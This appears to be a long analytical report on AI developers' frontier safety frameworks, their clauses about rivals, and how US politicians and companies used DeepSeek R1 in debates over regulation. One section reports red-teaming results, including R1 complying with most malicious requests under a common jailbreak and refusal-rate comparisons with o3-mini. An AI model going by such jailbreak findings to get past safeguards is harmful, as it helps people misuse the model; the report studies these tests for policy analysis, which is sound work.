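OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger much worse, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen that could kill millions. gpt-oss later stayed below High. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

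The rival clause applies when another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical ability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that kind of ability, so a rival's careless hacking model would not justify weaker precautions in biology. OpenAI sets itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards.
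- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, and it puts no number on "meaningfully". The fourth condition is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards, because even a filter that stopped one dangerous request in ten would be more protective. In that case, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards would depend almost entirely on how honestly it applied the third condition.

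A rival can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to that step. The company's leaders can also reject the panel's advice. That power is a good reason to take seriously the conclusion that Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

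### The case against the clause and the case for it

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and that companies were openly racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the risks. He was talking about the race in general, and Fortune connected his statement to the clause. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, addressed the clause directly, saying that competitive pressure rather than safety governed the company's decisions.

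Their worry is well founded. A promise to take precautions matters most when a careless competitor is taking customers away, because that is when keeping it is most expensive. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its promise in that situation. If several companies have such clauses, one careless developer could lead all of them to lower their safeguards.

The argument in favour also supposes that a rival has released an unprotected model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon. Attackers can use that model instead, so OpenAI's strict filters stop few of them but still block some legitimate biologists. Those biologists may switch to the rival, giving the less careful company more money and influence. Google DeepMind (2025) made a related point about protecting models from theft, which it called a "collective-action problem" because one developer's security does much less good if the others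 have none.

It may also be better to have such a clause in writing. A company under enough pressure would probably lower its safeguards whatever its policy said. OpenAI has at least promised to announce when it does so, and critics can check its conduct against the four conditions.

### Anthropic had written one first

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 15 October 2024 has a clause about rivals in a footnote. The policy appeared five weeks before DeepSeek previewed R1, so R1 can't have caused the clause. The table compares the four policies.

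| Policy | What could let the developer do less | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 15 October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | To acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate |
| Meta, 3 February 2025 | Other models can already do the same harm | Nothing specific |
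| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards | To meet the four conditions |

Anthropic's clause was looser than OpenAI's in two ways. Anthropic could invoke it when a rival was about to cross a threshold, before the rival's model was dangerous, and it did not promise to remain more careful than the rival. But Anthropic did promise to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate, which OpenAI did not. Regulation would address the collective action problem itself, while OpenAI's conditions only limit OpenAI's own response to rivals.

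OpenAI had evidently studied Anthropic's policy, since it notes in a footnote to its own framework that two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's updated version. The most likely basis for OpenAI's clause is therefore a policy that an American competitor wrote before R1.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a vaguer provision, under which the company's adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This can apply when other companies have simply promised less, even if no rival has released anything dangerous. The framework also lets Google DeepMind lower the recommended level of security for a model that is not meaningfully different from widely available ones, as long as those have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks.

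Meta (2025) had no separate clause on rivals and hardly needed one. Under its framework, Meta stops developing a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, unless it can reduce the risk. A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's would therefore stay below the threshold. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised this wording as a subtle way of narrowing the thresholds.

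Meta's lower threshold also shifts as rivals' models improve. Under it, Meta does not release a model that gives attackers "significant uplift", meaning a large improvement in what they can do. Meta measures uplift partly by comparing people who use the new model with people who have only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Better rival models help the second group, so an equally dangerous Meta model gives less uplift.

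Google DeepMind and Meta published their documents about two weeks after R1, but an earlier commitment explains the timing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, both companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. Google DeepMind had already published a first version in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. R1 might have influenced the wording, since the companies could have made late edits, but nothing in either document suggests that it did.

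### How small increases in risk add up

All four policies rely on marginal risk, the same kind of comparison that OpenAI later made between gpt-oss and Chinese models. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes heightened marginal risk as a feature of the dangers that frameworks are best suited to address. A model poses heightened marginal risk if it is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This test is sensible when the existing tool is a library book, since refusing to repeat the book's contents makes nobody safer, but it is more troublesome when the tool is another company's AI, because that company may be making the same comparison.

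As with open releases, small increases can then add up. Suppose that the chance of a severe attack with AI's help is 1% a year. Five developers each decide that they may loosen their safeguards if this raises the overall chance by no more than a fifth. The first developer raises it from 1% to 1.2%. The second compares its own plan with 1.2% and raises the chance to 1.44%. After all five have done this,

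overall chance = 1% × 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5%

The risk is now two and a half times what it was.

If all five had to compare the result with the original 1%, the first developer would use up the whole allowance and the second would have to stop. Some frameworks use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. To judge how much a model helps with biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2024 policy used the online resources of 2023. A new Chinese model therefore can't make an OpenAI model look less dangerous on that test. But the rival clause allows a moving baseline at the next step, when the company decides how much protection the dangerous model needs.

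Whether a company does harm by lowering its safeguards depends largely on what attackers do when it blocks them. Suppose 100 people try to misuse OpenAI's model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If all 90 succeed with a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards have prevented no attacks. If 60 succeed that way and the other 30 give up, perhaps because they can't run the rival's model or don't know about it, the safeguards have prevented 30 attacks. OpenAI would have to estimate that number to apply its third condition honestly, which would be hard because people who give up leave little trace.

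### R1 refused too little but could not do enough harm

Several teams tested how R1 responded to harmful requests. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, sent the same 1,260 unsafe prompts to R1 and o3-mini. The prompts covered 14 subjects, such as terrorism, self-harm and financial crime, and used various writing styles and kinds of persuasion. R1 gave unsafe answers to 151 prompts (12.0%) and o3-mini to 15 (1.2%).

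The two models were tested under different conditions. The team used a version of R1 with 70 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size of the full model, because the full model did not fit on its computer. It ran that version without any outside filter, but could reach o3-mini only through OpenAI's service. For 565 of the prompts, the service returned a policy violation message, apparently because a filter had stopped them before they reached the model. Excluding those, o3-mini gave 15 unsafe answers to the remaining 695 prompts, or 2.2%. That is still far below R1's 12%, although the filter had probably removed the worst requests. The team had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme. People checked only the answers that an AI grader had not already marked as safe.

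In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a similar result for the stronger May 2025 update of R1. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around refusals, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which wants to promote American AI, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

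DeepSeek gave a milder assessment in its paper on R1. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and higher when combined with the filtering system in DeepSeek's own service. People who download the weights can run the model without that system.

These tests measure how readily a model agrees to help, not how useful that help is. A model that knows only what is in a textbook adds little danger, even if it answers every question about weapons. One that can guide an amateur through the whole process could be far more dangerous if someone finds a way past its refusals, even if it normally refuses 99% of such questions. Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached High by testing a version that hardly ever refuses, and later counts refusals as one of the safeguards.

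R1 therefore met only half of the clause's trigger. It lacked safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, but it almost certainly didn't have High ability. OpenAI wrote in the same document that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. R1 was at best about as good as o1, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. The May update is unlikely to have changed this, because the gpt-oss risk paper found that OpenAI's retrained open model was generally slightly ahead of the updated R1 in biology and still below High.

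R1 could still have given OpenAI a reason to write the clause. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. R1 had just shown how quickly an open model could follow a closed one of similar ability. A company that expected to reach High within months might well have wanted a rule ready for a downloadable rival at the same level. OpenAI's reasons for the update included the growing number of companies with frontier models and their "continual" proliferation. DeepSeek fits that description, but so do xAI and Meta, and OpenAI named none of them.

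### Other rules that companies loosened in early 2025

On 4 February 2025, the same day it published its new framework, Google dropped the list of uses it would not pursue from its AI principles. The list had been there since 2018 and included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a company post that there was a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead it and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security.

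Google's stated reason for its change was closer to the race-ahead reading than any other given in those weeks, and the change came eight days after the sell-off. It counts as erosion in written policy, because Google withdrew a promise it had made. But Google's post did not mention DeepSeek, and the company had American competitors to consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to US defence work during 2024. A new administration that wanted closer ties with technology companies had also just taken office.

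OpenAI loosened its content rules that month. It revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to put more weight on intellectual freedom and to have the models discuss controversial subjects instead of avoiding them. In March, when it launched a new image generator, it began to allow more pictures of public figures, as well as hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings. It said it wanted to replace blanket refusals with rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. Some critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to please the Trump administration, which the company denied. The changes had little to do with the severe dangers that frameworks cover, such as models helping people build weapons.

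OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its framework in April is harder to judge. The previous version had treated a model's power to persuade people as one of the dangers to test for before release. OpenAI said it would instead handle this through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its reasons were that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

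Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Mowshowitz was also unconvinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that the Critical level of the dropped category described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to measure before release and much less clear-cut than help with a biological attack.

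The criteria that excluded persuasion came partly from Meta, again an American rival. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework from two months earlier had informed its list, and four of OpenAI's five criteria closely match Meta's. A company can therefore lower its standards by copying a rival's policy as well as by racing to compete with its products.

Persuasion later reappeared in developers' safety documents. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the risks it covers. If competition had been pushing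 all developers to drop the subject, Google DeepMind would have had no reason to add it.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, noticed that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. OpenAI still intended to test the effects of fine-tuning when it planned to release a model's weights, and it ran such tests for gpt-oss.

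In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its promise to strongly protect models that had crossed certain thresholds from theft. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that this standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned, without mentioning competitors, that the main biological danger came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few employees with stolen weights would not much affect that danger.

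Some safeguards against misuse grew stronger after R1's release, when developers were supposedly becoming less careful. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying stricter protections to its most capable models, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed the classifiers to comply with its own policy, that their costs were reasonable, and that some other companies then added similar filters for biological weapons. This is a modest example of the "race to the top" that the company had hoped for.

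### Anthropic rewrites its promises

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, 13 months after R1, when Anthropic replaced its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic had promised in the first version to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding measures are now mostly in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

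Anthropic explicitly cited competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

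Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Some of the protections it had planned for later models might be impossible without government help, such as defence against the most capable national hacking agencies, a defence that a RAND report had described as "currently not possible".

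This is the best evidence in any of the policies that competition weakens written safeguards. Anthropic dropped a burdensome promise, said rivals were part of the reason, and had little to gain from admitting it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The link to R1 is much weaker. Anthropic did not name DeepSeek, and the political climate it complained of, which favoured competitiveness over safety, has several causes.

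The new policy replaces the old footnote with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy contains no such promise for the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
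| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
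| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The first promise closely follows the race model, in which a leader takes more care when its lead is larger. A release like R1 could therefore matter more under this policy than it did in 2025. If a careless developer caught up with Anthropic at this level, the first promise would lapse because Anthropic had lost its lead, and the second would not apply because a competitor was careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises don't cover, but that leaves the decision to its managers at the time. This case is no longer remote, because Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Later that month, it delayed training its next model.

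The new version is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its chief executive needs the explicit agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. Where the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make the kind of slow accumulation in the example with five developers harder to overlook, but they don't prevent it.

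Other companies moved in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 omits the words that had made its adoption of the measures depend on other developers, and Google DeepMind did not restore them to that passage in April 2026. The framework still says that some measures will protect society only if everyone applies them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which succeeded its 2025 policy, replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute". A model can contribute substantially to an attack even if a rival's model could do so, so Meta can no longer clear a model just because a similar one exists.

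There is no public sign that any developer has invoked a rival clause. OpenAI's rules require it to announce any use of its clause. Google DeepMind and Meta never promised an announcement, so they could have given weight to competitors' models without outsiders knowing. Anthropic did not need its clause, because it changed the policy before any rival had met the conditions. It wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen".

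## How politicians and companies used R1 against safety rules

AI developers write their own safety policies, so only governments can make all of them take the same precautions. In 2025 OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek when they asked the US government not to restrict them, while Anthropic cited it when asking for more government testing. The companies had mostly wanted these things before R1 came out. Several prominent opponents of regulation didn't mention DeepSeek. The main attempt to block state AI laws failed in Congress.

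### The first speeches

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" on 27 January 2025, in a speech to House Republicans in Miami. The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), shows that he had just said he revoked President Biden's "destructive artificial intelligence regulations" the week before so that companies could focus on "being the best". He welcomed DeepSeek's cheaper method, though he said nobody really knew whether the reports were true, and promised to "unleash our tech companies".

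Trump mentioned DeepSeek in only a few sentences of a long speech about tariffs, taxes and immigration. He did not say that R1 was a reason to deregulate, though listeners could easily have concluded that it was. He had revoked Biden's AI order before the panic over R1, and he said he did so because the order had made companies too "woke".

Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, said the same day that people were calling "today's announcement from China" AI's "Sputnik moment" (*Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Record, 2025). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had used that phrase on X, as Steidler notes in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*. R1 had been out for a week when Schumer spoke, so he was reacting to the market panic rather than the release.

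Schumer gave a longer speech soon afterwards, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind "everywhere". He called for bipartisan legislation and investment but did not ask Congress to drop or add any safety rule. He presented R1 as a reason to continue the AI work he had begun in the previous Congress.

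Vice President J.D. Vance argued against heavy AI regulation in his *Remarks* (2025) at the Paris summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

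Vance never named DeepSeek in his Paris speech, two weeks after the panic over R1. He argued that regulation protects established companies from new ones, reduces jobs and growth, and leads to censorship. He also mentioned "hostile foreign adversaries" that use AI to rewrite history and spy on people, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. But he used them as a reason to protect American AI from theft and misuse, not as a reason to remove safety rules.

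### What four companies asked the White House for

On 6 February the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to the White House (2025). The four companies' comments are a tiny sample of these, but the four were among the leading American developers. The administration had said the plan should strengthen American leadership and prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Companies therefore had good reason to present whatever they wanted as a way of staying ahead of China.

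OpenAI used R1 in its arguments more than the others did. In the company's submission of 13 March, its policy chief Lehane (2025) wrote that R1's abilities were "at best on par with several US models", but the release showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He then argued that American state AI laws benefit China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

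Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. A single office, perhaps a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, would help test models and share intelligence about threats. In return for taking part, companies would get protection from state rules on "frontier model security". His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor had vetoed it in September 2024, four months before R1.

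This is the clearest case of a company using R1 against safety rules, because OpenAI wanted voluntary commitments in place of legal duties. Lehane was right that enforcement is uneven, particularly for open weights, which no state can recall. But that shows only that state laws might fail to restrain DeepSeek. He didn't estimate how much time or money companies would spend obeying those laws, so he didn't show that they would make America lose its lead.

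Ball counted "781 and counting" AI bills in the states, a figure that covers every AI subject, including deepfakes and hiring. In all of 2025, state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills and enacted 145 of them, or 12%, according to AllMind's *Trump's campaign to preempt state AI regulation faces resistance*. Ball's prediction of a thousand bills was about right, but the number of bills introduced is a poor guide to how many rules companies would face.

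Lehane also cited competition with China to argue for policies unrelated to safety testing. He wanted the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material. Without that ability, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also suggested that countries wanting easy access to American AI technology should ban some Chinese equipment and models from their data centres. He called DeepSeek, which is owned by a hedge fund, "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving evidence for either claim. One critic told GZERO Media (2025) that OpenAI felt threatened by DeepSeek's cheap open models and was using national security "to advance their commercial goals".

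In a submission quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta opposed export controls on open models because they would allow "Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard". Such controls would have made it harder for Meta to release its Llama models internationally. They could also have kept some people from getting dangerous models, so Meta's request counts as using R1 to argue against a possible safeguard.

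Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) does not mention DeepSeek, but Google wanted much the same thing as OpenAI. It asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, complained that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks", and argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model. It supported government tests for biological and cyber dangers if they were voluntary. Axios's *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that IBM also wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

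Anthropic (2025) instead cited R1 as a reason for more government testing. It reported that the model had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious. Anthropic conceded that R1 was not yet capable enough to threaten national security, but thought a later open model might be. It wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether American or foreign. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, build a team of specialists and give them secure computers. If the evidence showed critical risks, it thought the law should require developers to test for them.

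Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports. It wanted to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which is weaker than the best chips for initial training but very good at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in large amounts. Buyers in many countries could then order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit. It did not cite R1 in support of these controls.

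Casey Newton observed in Platformer that the companies had largely stopped using the word "safety". He found it once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions, and not at all in Meta's. His count for OpenAI is too low. Lehane used the word at least three times, though one was in a request for "pro-growth safety and security policies". Anthropic also mostly avoided the word and wrote about national security instead, although it asked for more safety work than the other three. The change in vocabulary probably had more to do with the new administration than with R1.

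### Chip controls and safety tests in Congress

Some members of Congress responded to R1 by trying to restrict China. On 29 January, two days after the sell-off, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology between the US and China. In April the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek. According to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), the committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore.

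Both supporters and critics of export controls on chips cited R1. The Center for AI Safety defended the controls, citing the argument in a RAND commentary that America should be "very glad" DeepSeek had about 2,000 weaker chips and not 200,000 of Nvidia's latest. Atalan, writing for CSIS, thought R1 showed that controls "cannot kill innovation". He wanted narrower restrictions with better enforcement, and public investment in open models and in programmes to test models for bias.

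A Senate hearing on 8 May focused mainly on how to stay ahead of China. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired it, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes all three, argues that treating AI as an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation. Cruz did want lighter rules. But a politician could accept that there was a race and still support regulation, as Cantwell did when she helped lead the opposition to a ban on state AI laws a few weeks later.

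Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) testified to the House on 25 June that DeepSeek's models posed the same dangers as American ones "but without the interventions" that companies like Anthropic used to reduce them. He said that DeepSeek mainly intervened to make its models conform to Communist Party doctrine. He overstated this, because DeepSeek had also trained R1 to be harmless, and even a small version of it answered most unsafe prompts safely. His claim that American models refused more was better supported.

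Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, then asked Clark how Congress could "require or incentivize safety evaluations of foreign AI systems" before they spread in America (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Such a law could keep some unsafe models off American app stores, but it would not make American developers more careful. It would also be hard to apply to R1, which people could download from anywhere.

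### How the texts divide

The table covers the main texts except Hawley's bill and the May hearing, where the speakers wanted different things. The last column is blank where the speaker or author did not name DeepSeek.

| Text, all from 2025 | Named DeepSeek? | Main request | How it used R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump in Miami, 27 January | Yes | To "unleash" technology companies | Against rules, by implication |
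| Schumer in the Senate, late January | Yes | Bipartisan laws and investment | For investment |
| Vance in Paris, 11 February | No | Less regulation | |
| Anthropic's submission, 6 March | Yes | Government testing and tighter chip controls | For safety work |
| OpenAI's submission, 13 March | Yes | Protection from state laws, and bans on some Chinese technology | Against rules, and for restrictions on China |
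| Google's submission, 13 March | No | Protection from state laws | |
| Meta's submission, March | Yes | No export controls on open models | Against rules |
| House committee report, April | Yes | Tighter chip controls | For restrictions on China |
| Clark's testimony, June | Yes | Work on misuse and accidents | For safety work |
| Stevens's question to Clark | Yes | Safety tests of foreign models | For safety work |
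| AI Action Plan, July | No | Fewer rules, more open models and more government testing | |

Eight of the eleven texts named DeepSeek. Three cited it as a reason against rules, three as a reason for safety work, and two as a reason for restrictions on China. OpenAI's submission is counted in two of these groups. Schumer cited it only to ask for investment and unspecified legislation. Counting Hawley's bill would add one to the group for restrictions.

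These numbers make the argument for safety look more popular than it was. Two of the three texts in that group came from Anthropic, and the third was a question to an Anthropic executive. The other side included the president and OpenAI. Still, three of the six texts that called for fewer rules did not mention DeepSeek, so the case for fewer rules could evidently be made without R1.

### How officials and the public talked about DeepSeek

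Liu and Widder studied how people in the US and China talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1. They compared US government documents, articles on the website of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They linked three themes with physical things: national sovereignty with chips, the belief that bigger is better with data centres, and openness with files of model weights.

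The four groups gave very different accounts of the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had used:

| Source | Main view of the chips |
|---|---|
| US government | Export controls can hold China back, but chips are leaking through |
| Xinhua | The American blockade has failed |
| Reddit | What matters is Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | China still depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips |

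American officials and Chinese state media both described a contest between nations but drew opposite conclusions from the same hardware. Xinhua wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu also celebrated DeepSeek but were more cautious about how independent it had made China.

Liu and Widder describe a circle in which people use talk of a race to justify policies, then cite the results of those policies as proof of the race. For example, Nvidia made weaker chips for China because of export controls. DeepSeek did well with them, and American officials treated its success as a reason for more controls. Similarly, US officials argued for more energy and faster data centre construction, even though R1 seemed to show that a good model needed less computing power than people had thought.

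Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". This goes a little too far, because DeepSeek had come close to OpenAI on difficult tests, whatever commentators said. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the narrower, better-supported claim that the race to build AGI is mostly between American companies, and that people in the West increasingly use the story of a race with China to justify policies that benefit those companies. The OpenAI testers who complained in April 2025 about short deadlines also seem to have blamed American rivals.

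The study is good evidence that people could use R1 to support almost any position they already held. It is weaker evidence of what R1 changed, because texts from the months after the release can't show whether officials talked about Chinese AI differently before it. Reddit and Zhihu also attract people interested in technology, so neither represents the general public.

### What happened to the laws

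The strongest attempt to stop state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The bill, which was mainly about taxes and spending, passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. The House vote is therefore weak evidence of whether R1 had persuaded anyone.

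On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Some Republicans wanted to protect state laws on child safety and on copying musicians' voices, and many objected to the federal government overruling the states. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the ban was going to fail. Still, fear of China was not enough to win a majority for the ban, five months after a Democratic leader had called R1 a "wakeup call that Congress desperately needs".

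The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, which put some pressure on states without overriding their laws. But it called for more government testing of models. In *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for "strengthening safety testing" and noted that many of the recommendations matched its own submission. It still wanted stricter export controls and a requirement that developers disclose their safety practices.

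California adopted such a requirement in September, when its governor signed SB 53. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It requires less than SB 1047 would have, but R1 is unlikely to be the reason. The governor had vetoed SB 1047 before R1 came out, and legislators wrote SB 53 to avoid a second veto.

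On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also urged Congress to replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He could not abolish the laws himself, as Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote to OpenAI's submission, writing that overriding them "will require an act of Congress". Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to have safety plans and report incidents, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

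By the end of 2025, the two states had more safety rules for frontier developers than when R1 came out, while the federal government had fewer because Trump had revoked Biden's order.

In December, three days before his order against state laws, Trump also announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, Schumer objected that this would help China beat the United States. If fear of a narrowing lead had been the main motive for the order, it would be strange for the same administration to let China buy better chips in the same week. A general preference for fewer limits on business explains both decisions more easily.

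American politicians and companies were among those pushing for lighter rules in Europe. Vance complained in Paris about EU laws on online content and data protection, and that same week the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Google asked the US government to fight foreign rules that it thought required companies to reveal too much about their models. In November, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act.

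The Commission gave reasons other than R1, although the timing might suggest that R1 had an influence. It said governments were unlikely to agree on the liability law and technical standards for the AI Act were late. Europeans were also worried about falling behind before R1. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed excessive regulation for some of Europe's weakness in a September 2024 report. The proposed delay mainly concerned AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The obligations for developers of general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier safety, took effect in August 2025 as planned.

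### Did R1 change anyone's position?

The largest cut to federal safety rules can't have been a response to R1. On 20 January, the day R1 came out and a week before the panic, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Newton points out that Trump was keeping a 2024 campaign promise. Trump's order of 23 January, which commissioned the Action Plan, also came before the panic.

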